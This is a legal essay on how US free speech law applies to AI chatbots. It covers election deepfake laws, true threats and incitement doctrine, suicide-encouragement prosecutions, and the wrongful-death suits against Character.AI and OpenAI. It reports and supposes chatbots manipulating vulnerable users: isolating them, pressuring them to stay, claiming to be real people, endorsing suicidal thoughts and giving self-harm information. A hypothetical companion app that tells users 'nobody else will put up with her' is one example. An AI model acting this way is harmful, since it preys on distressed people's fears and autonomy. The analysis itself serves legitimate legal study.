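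One of them, AB 2839, let people sue over "materially deceptive" images, video or audio about elections. It covered AI-made or altered content that a reasonable person would take for an authentic recording, if it showed a candidate doing or saying something they hadn't and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or chances. It also covered some content about election officials and voting equipment. Satire was lawful only if labeled. The other bill, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove or label similar content when users reported it.

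Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to his lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024). Judge John Mendez blocked AB 2839 two weeks later and issued a final ruling against it the following summer (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)*, 2025).

California had compared AB 2839 to the rules against fraud and defamation. Mendez answered that fraud requires reliance and actual injury, while AB 2839 required neither. When the state argued that falsehoods meant to manipulate voters cause a legally recognised harm, he replied that under *Alvarez* an intention to deceive and manipulate is not enough. He was most concerned about who could sue. Normally only the victim can sue for fraud, but AB 2839 let almost anyone who received a deepfake sue, even if the defendant had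 merely reposted it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), which supported California, had compared AB 2839 to bans on impersonating officials or using someone's likeness without permission. Mendez noted that the Center, too, conceded that the law went further.

The law was also viewpoint-based, because a fake video that made a candidate look heroic would have been legal. It therefore faced strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections. He cited its evidence that deepfakes can affect voters, including robocalls in an imitation of Joe Biden's voice that told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. But he thought the state had not shown that narrower measures would fail, and suggested several:

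- a law against false speech that actually causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation
- a law against demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote
- a right to sue that belongs only to candidates whom the false speech has actually harmed

A chatbot that told supporters of one party to vote on Wednesday could fall within the second of these, but the invented study of rent control would not.

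Mendez also found AB 2839 unconstitutionally vague. A fake video in which a candidate calls for open borders might cost her votes in one district and win them in another, so nobody could predict whether it was "reasonably likely" to harm her. The state's lawyer would not say whether the law covered the Harris video. Google's threshold for manipulation has a similar weakness, since it depends on whether a model's influence would reasonably result in additional expected harm. That uncertainty is tolerable in a company's own policy, but a developer facing a penalty under such a standard could use the California decision to argue that it had no way of knowing in advance whether its model met the threshold.

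The US District Court for the Eastern District of California struck down the platform law for an unrelated reason. Its *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) held that the law conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Mendez did not rule on the free speech claims against the law. Because the ruling rests only on Section 230, it has limited bearing on chatbots, whose answers come from the company's own model rather than from another user.

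Headlines about a "struck-down" law overstate the rulings. The order on AB 2839 protects only Kohls and the other named challengers from enforcement. California appealed in September 2025, and MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that in January the state asked the Ninth Circuit to reinstate AB 2655. In the challengers' March 2026 brief, which is also about AB 2655, Alliance Defending Freedom argues that the law violates the First Amendment and Section 230, and that California never offered evidence that this kind of content had deceived a single voter. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute still lists the case as open.

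Another federal judge, Susan Watters, has since reached a similar result. She ruled for a political action committee accused of breaking Montana's new law on election deepfakes, as Hansen reported in September 2026 in *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

These laws concerned fabricated recordings, which are among the clearest examples of political deception. A law against chatbots that persuade voters with arguments, most of them accurate, would be harder to defend.

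### Missouri's letters to chatbot companies

A state can also stretch the idea of fraud without passing a new law. In July 2025 Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about their chatbots. Someone had asked several chatbots to rank the last five presidents by their record on antisemitism, and some had put Donald Trump last. Bailey reasoned that the companies presented their chatbots to consumers as sources of neutral fact, so biased answers could make that advertising deceptive. He demanded internal documents about how the companies selected and shaped what their chatbots told people.

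Part of this theory is sound. If a company advertised that it never adjusted its chatbot's answers about politicians, while secretly instructing the chatbot to favour one of them, it would be making a false claim about its product. A customer might well have bought the product because of that claim. An attorney general could investigate it just like a false claim about a car's mileage.

But Bailey's evidence was the ranking itself. Which president did most against antisemitism is a matter of opinion, so the ranking can't be checked against financial records, as the claim that 90 per cent of donations went to veterans could be. An official who calls the answer a misrepresentation has to decide what the right ranking would have been. Such a case is easier to bring under Missouri's consumer law than under fraud law, because the state does not have to prove that a company meant to mislead anyone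 or that a customer relied on the answer.

An attorney general with different politics could send much the same letter about a chatbot's answers on vaccines or abortion. Even if no case followed, the companies would have to pay for lawyers and documents, and the cheapest response would be to make their chatbots avoid the subject. Courts can intervene at this stage. In May 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld an order blocking a similar demand by Texas's attorney general, who had used a consumer protection law to seek documents from Media Matters, a liberal group that had criticised Musk's platform X. The judges thought the demand was probably retaliation for the group's reporting.

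## True threats: Counterman v. Colorado

A threat can harm people without deceiving them or taking their money. If a man tells his former wife that he will burn down her house, she may change the locks, send the children to their grandparents and lie awake listening for his car, even if he was bluffing. Serious statements that the speaker will commit unlawful violence are called "true threats", and the First Amendment does not protect them. They are the clearest example in American law of speech that the state may punish for its effect on the listener.

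Norton's *Fear and Free Speech* (2025) describes how many targets of threats stop going out, using the phone, posting online or making music. Norton counts this as a loss of speech as well as safety. But speakers also fear punishment, and a rule that eases targets' fear usually increases speakers' fear.

### Watts, Black and Elonis

The true threats category began with *Watts v. United States* (1969). At a protest in 1966, Robert Watts talked about being drafted and said that if the army made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Lyndon Johnson (Daily Herald, 2026). His listeners laughed, but a jury convicted him of threatening the president. The Supreme Court accepted that the government may punish true threats but reversed his conviction. It called the remark political hyperbole because of its setting, its conditional wording and the listeners' laughter.

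*Virginia v. Black* (2003) supplied the definition of a true threat. Virginia had made it a felony to burn a cross in order to intimidate someone, and it let juries treat the burning as evidence of that intent. Barry Black had led a Ku Klux Klan rally of 25 to 30 people on private land with the owner's permission. In a separate incident, two men had tried to burn a cross on an African American neighbour's lawn. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a state may ban cross burning meant to intimidate, and that it can punish a threat even if the speaker does not plan to carry it out. The ban protects people from fear and the disruption it causes, as well as from the chance of violence.

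But the Court threw out Black's conviction. Four justices objected to letting the burning by itself serve as proof of intent, since people also burn crosses to show solidarity at a rally or to make a film. In *Stalking, True Threats and the Evolving Meaning of Intent*, Smolla (2023) recalls that he argued the case for the challengers and told the Court, among other things, that the expression itself could not stand in for proof of intent.

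Lower courts then disagreed about what a speaker had to be thinking. The Supreme Court took up the question in *Elonis v. United States* (2015), the case of a man who had posted violent fantasies about his estranged wife on Facebook in the style of rap lyrics. It reversed his conviction because the jury had considered only how a reasonable person would understand the posts. *How Stalking Became Free Speech* notes that the justices based the reversal on the federal threats statute and avoided the First Amendment question.

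### The messages to Coles Whalen

In 2010 Coles Whalen, a singer-songwriter, answered a Facebook message from a stranger, Billy Counterman, who said he was a concert promoter. His next message struck her as bizarre, so she stopped replying. He kept writing for years, and whenever she blocked him he made a new profile. Whalen estimated that he sent thousands of messages.

Many of the messages were ordinary, such as an offer to pick something up at the shop. Others suggested that Counterman was watching Whalen ("Was that you in the white Jeep?"). In some hostile messages, he told her to die and wrote, "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." When she finally went to the police, she learned that officers had twice arrested him for threatening women. Howe reports in *Justices throw out Colorado man's stalking conviction in First Amendment dispute* that Whalen cancelled appearances, began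 carrying a gun and eventually left Colorado.

Prosecutors charged Counterman under a stalking law that covers repeated communication that causes serious emotional distress and would cause it in a reasonable person. They did not have to show that he understood how his messages came across. A jury convicted him, and a judge sentenced him to four and a half years. Colorado's appeals court judged the messages by how a reasonable person would read them, found that they were true threats, and upheld the conviction.

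### Recklessness as a buffer

In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court set the conviction aside by seven votes to two. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the seven, agreed that whether something is a threat depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it. But she held that to punish the speaker, the state must also prove he was at least reckless. A speaker is reckless if he is aware that others could take his words as threatening violence and "delivers them anyway", even if he does not want to frighten anyone.

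Kagan required proof of recklessness to reduce self-censorship. Suppose a tenant wants to post that his landlord "will pay for this", meaning only that he plans to sue. If he could go to prison because of how a stranger read the post, he might not write it. The recklessness requirement makes lawful speakers like him less likely to stay silent. It also lets some people who make real threats go free, because the state cannot prove what they were thinking. Kagan accepted this, but thought that requiring proof of intent would let too many threats go unpunished.

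She borrowed the idea mainly from defamation law. Smolla's account of the opinions shows that the mental state requirement differs between kinds of speech. The fraud row in the table below comes from *Madigan*.

| What the state or the person suing must show | Meaning | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The speaker wants the result | Incitement |
| Knowledge | The speaker knows the relevant fact, or is practically certain of the result | Fraud, which also requires intent to mislead |
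| Recklessness | The speaker knows of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and goes ahead | True threats; defamation of public figures |
| Negligence | The speaker should have known | Defamation of private people on public issues |
| No proof of fault | The speaker's state of mind does not matter | Bans on misleading commercial speech |

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined in part by Justice Neil Gorsuch, agreed with the result but thought the Court should have ruled more narrowly. She wrote that Counterman's offence was stalking, and that repeated unwanted contact raises fewer free speech problems than a single remark. She argued that history and precedent required intent for threats in general. She worried about online posts that reach people who don't know the context, and about juries misreading the language of religious and cultural minorities.

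Justice Amy Coney Barrett dissented, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas. She thought the existing test already protected innocent speakers, because few statements express an intent to commit violence and juries must consider the full context. She also found it perverse that private people would now have less protection from threats than from defamation. She thought the Court had chosen recklessness because it lay in the middle, and called this a "Goldilocks judgment". Thomas wrote separately to criticize the defamation precedents.

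The justices sent the case back, and Colorado could try again to prove it under the new standard. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* finds that the decision has had modest effects. Some state courts have vacated convictions because of faulty jury instructions, but none has struck down a stalking or harassment statute. Most state courts do not apply the recklessness requirement to civil protective orders, though a minority apply it in civil cases. A state seeking civil penalties from an AI company could therefore face different rules in different courts.

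### Incitement and slow manipulation

Incitement is harder to punish than a threat. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Klan leader who had talked at a rally about possible revenge against the government. The Court held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speech is directed to producing imminent lawless action and is likely to produce it. Four years later, the Court applied this test to a protester who had shouted that the crowd would take the street "later" or "again". It found his speech protected because he had at most urged something illegal at an indefinite future time.

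Kagan explained that incitement requires intent, while threats do not, because incitement is often very close to political advocacy, and earlier courts had let governments jail dissenters for such advocacy. She thought the lawful speech closest to a threat was usually less important than political advocacy and less likely to be prosecuted.

Suppose a chatbot talks to a man every night for six weeks about his landlord. It agrees that the landlord has humiliated him, then that complaints are useless, then that people like the landlord understand only force. One evening the man sets fire to the landlord's car. The messages in the second week came a month before the fire, and no single message made it likely. If the last message told him to go out and do it now, it might meet the test of imminence, but the earlier messages had done most of the persuading.

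Proving intent would be difficult too. Salib points out that models can produce dangerous output that no person wanted, and that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to intend harm. The test also requires a crime. If the chatbot had spent the six weeks persuading a diabetic to stop taking insulin, the state could not punish that speech under *Brandenburg*, because refusing medicine is legal.

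Salib also argues that because developers cannot control models precisely, effective safety rules must restrict some fairly harmless output as a buffer. A rule against helping to make nerve gas, for example, might also have to cover tear gas. *Counterman* creates the opposite buffer, leaving some dangerous speech unpunished so that people feel free to say lawful things.

### Where the comparison with manipulation breaks down

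The law on threats treats the effect on the listener as the injury, so Colorado could prosecute Counterman without pointing to a physical act or waiting for him to attack Whalen. Both features would suit a rule against manipulation. A state could argue that a lonely user who has cut off her friends at a chatbot's urging has already suffered harm, before she loses her savings or her health.

But a threat works only if its target recognises it. Whalen could hand over the messages and explain why they frightened her. Manipulation often works better when the target doesn't notice it, and the widow from the earlier example might tell a court that the chatbot had been a great comfort. A judge could still look for manipulation in the transcript, but the reviewers in the Google DeepMind study often disagreed about borderline replies.

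Threats can be ambiguous too. In 2025 James Comey, a former FBI director, posted a photograph of seashells arranged as "86 47". "Eighty-six" is slang for getting rid of something, and Donald Trump is the 47th president. The government has charged Comey with threatening Trump. Comey has asked a judge to dismiss the charges (KSL, *Comey says seashells post was political speech*), though Roberts (2026), in *Comey Tries to 86 the Seashells Case*, thought in October that the case might well reach trial. Still, everyone involved agrees that the post would be a crime if it were a serious expression of an intent to commit violence, whereas manipulation has no comparable definition.

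Threats also leave the listener less choice than persuasion does. A woman who hears that someone will burn down her house doesn't choose to be afraid, but someone whom a chatbot convinces to leave her husband has at least partly made up her own mind. The persuasion principle protects that process. The difference is smaller when a chatbot influences people mainly by frightening them. If it tells a user with panic attacks that she will collapse without it, she may have little more choice about her fear than Whalen had.

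Even so, the chatbot has not threatened to do anything illegal to her. Volokh links the exception for threats to the rule on speech integral to unlawful conduct, because a threat warns of a separate wrong. His example is a sign reading "White Applicants Only", which the state may ban because it warns people that an employer will illegally discriminate against them. "You will fall apart without me" does not warn of a separate wrong, but a threat to reveal her secrets unless she keeps paying probably does, since it is blackmail.

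Sermons, campaign speeches and charity appeals are the lawful speech most like manipulation, and the First Amendment protects them strongly. A court that followed Kagan's reasoning about neighbouring speech might therefore require the state to prove intent, as it must for incitement. Few developers intend to manipulate anyone, so a law that required intent would rarely apply to them.

Stalking may be a closer match than threats for manipulation that builds up over weeks. *The First Amendment Problem of Stalking* argues that most of the justices misread Colorado's law as a ban on threats. Sotomayor saw that the law covered a pattern of contact, in which the content of each message may not matter. But that contact was unwanted, whereas a chatbot user usually opens the app herself. Volokh adds that states cannot label all distressing speech "stalking" and punish it. Before *Counterman*, courts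 in Illinois and Minnesota had rejected laws on that ground.

A narrower rule could require a companion app to stop messaging a user who has told it to stop. The Supreme Court upheld a similar law in 1970, which let householders demand that a company stop mailing them advertisements. Such a rule would have helped Whalen, and no official would have to decide whether a message was manipulative.

### A company that knows its test results

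Suppose a company makes a companion app. Before release, its testers simulate 2,000 conversations in which a user who has described panic attacks says she wants a break from the app. In 6 per cent of them, the model generates a message saying that nobody else will put up with her. The managers read the results and release the app unchanged, because users who receive such messages keep their subscriptions longer.

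Because these messages are not true threats, a state would need a valid law covering them before recklessness could make the company liable. If it had one, the report would be strong evidence that the managers knew of the risk. If 50,000 distressed users tried to take a break, about 3,000 would probably receive such a message. The managers would be practically certain that the app would pressure some users, even though the risk to any particular user was small. Accepting that risk to lengthen subscriptions would be hard to justify to a jury.

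The case would look different if, after the test, the company had retrained the model, cut the rate to 0.3 per cent and begun monitoring real conversations. It would still have known of a risk, but a jury might find that it had taken the risk seriously and that the app's benefits justified the remaining risk.

A defence lawyer would point out that Counterman knew every word he had sent and disputed only whether he understood how they would sound, while the company's managers have read none of the real conversations. In her dissent, Barrett mentions a similar problem in obscenity law, where the state cannot punish a bookseller who doesn't know what is in the book. The company is more like a bookseller who has sampled 2,000 books from a warehouse and found 120 obscene ones. *Counterman* does not settle whether a sample is enough. Sunstein also leaves the standard for developers open. He would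 ask whether they were reckless or negligent and exactly what they did, and he compares claims for damages to lawsuits over defective products.

A recklessness rule could discourage testing, as a knowledge requirement could in fraud cases. The incentive to avoid testing is a little weaker here, because managers who suspect a problem and avoid looking into it may already be reckless. User complaints could show that they suspected it. But a small firm that never thought about distressed users would be merely negligent.

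A negligence standard would remove a company's advantage in not investigating, because a court could ask what a careful company would have found. *Counterman* rules out that standard for criminal threats. But it may be available for some of the app's messages, because the government can restrict misleading commercial speech without proving fault. A false warning that a user will lose all her saved conversations if she cancels could count as commercial speech, since its purpose is to keep her as a customer.

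A legislature that required testing could also limit the penalties for companies that promptly report and fix the problems they find. Similarly, American pilots who report their own accidental violations can often avoid a penalty. Companies that report problems but don't fix them should not get this protection.

Liability could make chatbots less useful to the people it is meant to protect. The easiest way to reduce the 6 per cent to zero is to make the model give a helpline number and end the conversation whenever someone sounds distressed. That response is a form of the self-censorship that concerned Kagan, and users who wanted to talk would be worse off. Courts will have to consider this risk in the lawsuits over suicides that followed chatbot conversations.

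### Punishing a threat and restricting a model

*Counterman* concerned messages that one man had sent to one woman, so it gives little support to a law that restricts a model for its ability to write threats. Any model that can write dialogue for a crime novel has that ability.

*Virginia v. Black* suggests a problem with a threshold based on an AI system's ability to produce threatening language. Virginia could punish people who burned crosses to intimidate others, but it could not treat the burning itself as proof of that intent. A state that treated a high score on a test of threatening language as proof of a threat would similarly fail to prove intent.

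The state has more power to act once a model produces actual threats. Sunstein thinks a court could order the people responsible to stop an AI system's unprotected speech if they can. He also thinks a law could require developers to keep their models from spreading specific kinds of unprotected speech, including extortion, which California's SB 53 also mentions. But he warns that a law forbidding AI to produce any unprotected speech might be too vague, because the categories are complicated.

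Users are responsible for the threats they order, as they are for fraud. A man who tells an AI agent to frighten his former wife has the purpose that even Justice Sotomayor would require. If he asks it only to "get her to answer me" and it starts threatening her, he may not be reckless at first, but he probably is if he reads the messages and lets it continue.

A state could regulate some of what such an agent does without considering its words. Counterman had to make a new profile by hand each time Whalen blocked him, while an agent could make hundreds. The state could forbid software from creating accounts to get around a block, whether the next message was a threat or something harmless, like Counterman's offer of homegrown tomatoes.

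## Lawsuits over deaths and self-harm after chatbot conversations

Billy Counterman frightened a woman who wanted him to stop writing to her. Cases are harder for courts when someone welcomes a conversation and then harms themselves. Before chatbots were common, the highest courts of Massachusetts and Minnesota disagreed about whether urging someone towards suicide could itself be a crime. Families have since raised similar questions in lawsuits against chatbot companies.

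### Human speakers

Conrad Roy, 18, died by suicide in Massachusetts in July 2014. He and Michelle Carter, who was 17, had rarely met, but they had exchanged messages for almost two years, often about his depression. At first she urged him to get professional help. In his last weeks she helped him plan his suicide, told him his family would accept it and scolded him for delaying. He began an attempt and then broke it off, as he had before. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to go on and did not call anyone for help.

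A juvenile court judge convicted Carter of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts, 2019). The trial judge found that her messages over the 12 days before Roy's death were reckless but did not cause it, because he was still making his own decisions. The judge found that she did cause his death when he stopped his attempt and she told him by phone to continue. Nobody recorded the call, so this finding depended heavily on a message Carter sent to a friend two months later.

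Carter argued that the state had punished her for speech. The Massachusetts court answered that the law of manslaughter does not mention speech, and that she had merely used words to commit the crime. It treated her words as speech integral to criminal conduct. It added that the conviction would survive strict scrutiny, because the state has a compelling interest in preserving life and had punished only pressure that overpowers a person's will to live. The court distinguished such pressure from general debate about suicide and from a family's conversation with a dying relative.

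After *Chiles*, the claim that Carter's words were part of a crime looks weaker. Suicide was not a crime, so the only offence was the killing she was supposed to have committed with those words. Calvert argues in *The First Amendment and Speech Urging Suicide* that courts should apply the incitement test to such cases, which would require the state to prove more. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear Carter's appeal in 2020.

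The Massachusetts court described pressure "preying upon well-known weaknesses, fears, anxieties and promises", which is close to the researchers' definition of manipulation. The conviction is therefore an example of a state punishing manipulation that led to a lawful act. But the conviction depended on a death, the speaker's close knowledge of the victim's illness, and a single instruction given at a particular moment.

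William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota man, looked for suicidal people online and posed as a caring young nurse who also planned to die. Two of the people he wrote to, Mark Drybrough in England and Nadia Kajouji in Canada, killed themselves. Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. In *State of Minnesota v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Supreme Court of Minnesota struck down the bans on advising and encouraging suicide but upheld the ban on assisting it. The court reversed his convictions because the trial judge had found only that he advised and encouraged the suicides.

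The state had argued that Melchert-Dinkel's speech fell into three unprotected categories. The court found that the speech was not integral to criminal conduct, because suicide was legal in Minnesota, England and Canada, and it refused to extend that category to conduct that is harmful but legal. Nor was the speech incitement, since suicide was not a lawless action. The fraud argument failed because Melchert-Dinkel, although he lied throughout, had gained nothing of material value.

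The Minnesota court therefore applied strict scrutiny. It thought a ban on assisting suicide was narrow enough because it covered only giving a particular person what he needs to carry it out, but that a ban on encouraging suicide was too broad. Such a ban could cover someone who tells a friend that suicide is sometimes justified, which is an opinion on a public question.

The court also held that words alone can assist a suicide, for example by instructing someone in a method. A dissenting justice objected that assisting should require a physical act, and worried that the law could otherwise apply to books on suicide. The majority replied that the law covered only speech directed at an individual. The law review note *Minnesota's Criminalization of Assisted Suicide* also criticises the state's courts for extending the ban to "mere speech".

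Massachusetts punished a speaker for pressuring someone toward suicide. Minnesota could punish giving practical information about suicide but had to tolerate encouragement, even from a man who lied to suicidal people in order to encourage them. Under the Minnesota rule, a chatbot's most legally risky reply would be an instruction, while in Massachusetts it could be a message that pressed a wavering user to go on. Both courts gave weight to the fact that the speaker had addressed one person, as a chatbot normally does.

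### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Prosecutors cannot charge a chatbot with manslaughter, and they could rarely show that an employee knew about a particular conversation, so most chatbot cases are civil suits for damages. The First Amendment applies to these suits too, because the risk of a large award can silence a speaker as effectively as a fine.

Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had spent ten months using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025), Judge Anne Conway summarised Garcia's allegations, which a judge must accept as true at that stage. Sewell became attached to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. He withdrew from his family and left his school basketball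 team. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media. In the last exchange, a character asked him to "come home".

Garcia sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which had supplied computing power and later licensed the model. She claimed that the app was a defective product and that the companies were responsible for a wrongful death. She also accused them of intentionally inflicting emotional distress, profiting unjustly and breaking Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices.

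The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred all the claims, because users have a right to receive what the characters write. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* describes a "mountain" of cases supporting Character Technologies. In those cases, courts dismissed suits that blamed media companies for speech, including speech that had allegedly led a child to suicide.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to assert the rights of young men in challenging an Oklahoma law against selling them beer. She also cited a 1983 decision about a talking cat to support the point that the chatbot had no rights of its own.

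But those rights mattered only if the output was speech, and Conway thought the defendants had not explained "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared Character.AI's characters to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects. She replied that the Supreme Court protected games because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and play, so resembling a game was not enough.

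Conway found more help in Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Barrett wrote that a platform makes an expressive choice when it writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a certain position. She was less sure that anyone makes such a choice if the owners ask an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide which posts are hateful. Character.AI's output seemed to Conway more like the AI tool's decisions, and she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech "at this stage".

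Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, and she could have returned to the question once she had evidence about how the model worked. Titles such as Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) can give the impression that she ruled it unprotected. FIRE, a free speech group, calls her reasoning "cursory" on its page about *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling "misses the mark".

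The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, so the law on defective products did not apply. Conway accepted that courts do not generally treat words or ideas as products. But a Florida court had treated Lyft's app as a product in a man's suit over a driver it had allegedly distracted, because his complaint was about the app and not about any idea in it. Garcia complained about the conversations, but also about missing age checks, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and characters that imitated human mannerisms. Conway reasoned, as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". She allowed the product claims so far as they concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

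FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) backed the defendants' attempt to appeal the speech question early. The case settled in January 2026 without a trial or an appeals court ruling on the question. Conway's order remains the best-known decision on the subject, but no other judge has to follow it.

### The cases against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. Adam had first used ChatGPT for homework. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the parents' claim that ChatGPT coached him towards suicide and systematically isolated him from the people he loved. Their lawyer called the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper.

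OpenAI's answer, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), focused on causation. The company said that Adam had told ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts that began several years before he used it, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury might accept that this breaks the link between the conversations and his death. The Raines could use the same figure against OpenAI, as evidence that ChatGPT had plenty of signs that something was wrong. In *Carter*, the trial judge was able to identify one decisive instruction. A case built on months of conversation may have no such moment, although a civil jury needs less certainty than a criminal court and will have a written record of the conversations.

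In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy ordered *Raine* and other suits against OpenAI combined into a single San Francisco proceeding. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve suits. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about harming themselves. Under the Minnesota court's reasoning, giving out that information would be the easiest of the three to punish. More cases have followed, including three that Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents families, announced in October.

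State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, but they filed separately, so courts could reach different answers. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

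The allegation about safety claims may be the easiest to defend under the First Amendment because it concerns what OpenAI told customers about its product. Those statements are commercial speech, so a court would not have to decide whether ChatGPT's own output is speech. The states still have to identify a claim that someone can check. A claim that ChatGPT always refers users in a crisis to a helpline would be much easier to compare with the company's records than a vague claim that it is safe. A company that promised less would be harder to sue on this ground, however its chatbot behaved.

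By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on a First Amendment defence in the suits against OpenAI. Such a ruling could come from a case about violence against others. A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she has told the federal court the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that another federal judge refused in April 2026 to pause a suit over two deaths while the California cases proceed. The California families were still in court in December.

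### Is the output speech?

Scholars in this debate mostly agree that a model has no rights, that no employee writes its replies, and that people read those replies much as they read anything else. They disagree about which of these facts matters most.

Salib argues that no person with First Amendment rights is communicating when a chatbot produces text. Barrett's doubts about the AI moderator support that view. The reply is that developers do make expressive choices. A company that trains its model to be gentle with the bereaved, or to refuse to argue for suicide, has made a choice about what the model will say and why. But that choice sets only the model's general manner and some limits, and it may have little to do with the sentence that a family is suing over.

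A company that claims its chatbot's output as its own speech risks having a jury hold it responsible as the author. Character Technologies avoided this risk by relying on its users' First Amendment rights. Law professor Eric Goldman found this position odd in his commentary on the ruling, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He wrote that if the defendants were neither the listeners nor the publishers, their First Amendment role was unclear.

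TechFreedom, Lyons and FIRE focus more on what would happen without protection. If a chatbot's words are not speech, a state that dislikes its answers on abortion or policing could forbid them. FIRE's brief describes AI as a pervasive tool for communicating, finding information and creating knowledge. Lyons points out that the usual exceptions to protection would still apply, which would help someone whom a chatbot has cheated. Those exceptions would help the families less, because in *Melchert-Dinkel* none of them covered a man who had intentionally done what the families accuse a chatbot of doing.

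Listeners' rights offer a middle position because they do not depend on a protected speaker. Barthold thinks they justify full protection for chatbots, while Salib expects them to trigger a weaker test in most cases. A court could decide between these views by asking how much a rule would burden people who want to hear the output. Stopping adults from discussing suicidal thoughts with a chatbot would burden them heavily, while letting parents block sexual characters, or letting users turn off a chatbot's pleas to stay, would give listeners more control over what they hear.

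This position has its own difficulty, because the person harmed was also a listener who chose the conversation. Garcia's lawyers objected to letting the company speak for its users. Conway's comparison with the beer seller works when seller and customer want the same thing, but a company accused of contributing to a boy's death is awkwardly placed to represent him. It can more plausibly represent the millions of other users if the family seeks a court order changing the app. Damages for one death affect those users less directly, though a large enough award would make the company change the app for everyone.

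The older cases about songs and films also fit chatbots imperfectly. A song is the same for every listener, and its author does not know that one of them is in danger, whereas a chatbot replies to one person, who may have just described his state of mind. In that respect the chatbot is closer to Carter than to a record company, although nobody at the developer knows about the danger as she did.

### Suing over design

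Families can avoid much of this dispute by basing their claim on how the company built the chatbot. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* explains that product suits usually allege a mistake in manufacturing, a dangerous design or a failure to warn. McWaters and Stubblefield (2026) note in *AI-Based Technologies and Products Liability Law* that lawyers had already tried terms such as "defect" and "design choices" in claims about social media before applying them to AI. Some features are easier than others to criticise separately from what the chatbot said.

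| Feature | What a family could argue | How far the argument depends on the words |
|---|---|---|
| No age check | A 14-year-old could open an account | Little, though the conversations must be unsuitable for children |
| Unlimited sessions | A distressed user could carry on all night | Little, since a limit would apply to any subject |
| Memory | The app stored his fears and drew on them later | Partly, because the harm depends on how it used them |
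| No effective response to a crisis | The app kept talking after he described his plans | Partly, since someone or something must read the messages to notice |
| Simulated affection | The app imitated a person who loved him | Almost entirely, because the affection consists of words |

A chatbot's memory can fall between the two. Megan Garcia (2025) complained to a Senate committee about "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A state could limit what a company stores about a child without reviewing any of the chatbot's replies. But the same memory could let a chatbot recall that a user has a sister he trusts and suggest that he call her.

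Simulated affection is harder to separate from speech. Character.AI's characters showed a typing indicator, wrote "Uhm" and often insisted that they were real people. A designer could remove the indicator without changing what the characters said, and a disclosure rule could correct the false claim to be a real person. But "I love you" is neither a defect in the ordinary sense nor a checkable fact, and novelists often write it.

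Defendants object that the harm in all these cases still comes from the words. If Character.AI had kept its memory, human manner and endless sessions, but its characters had reliably told Sewell to talk to his parents, his mother would probably have had no lawsuit. Conway's answer is that the design made the harmful conversations possible. This only partly answers the objection, because the printing press in Volokh's example also makes harmful speech possible.

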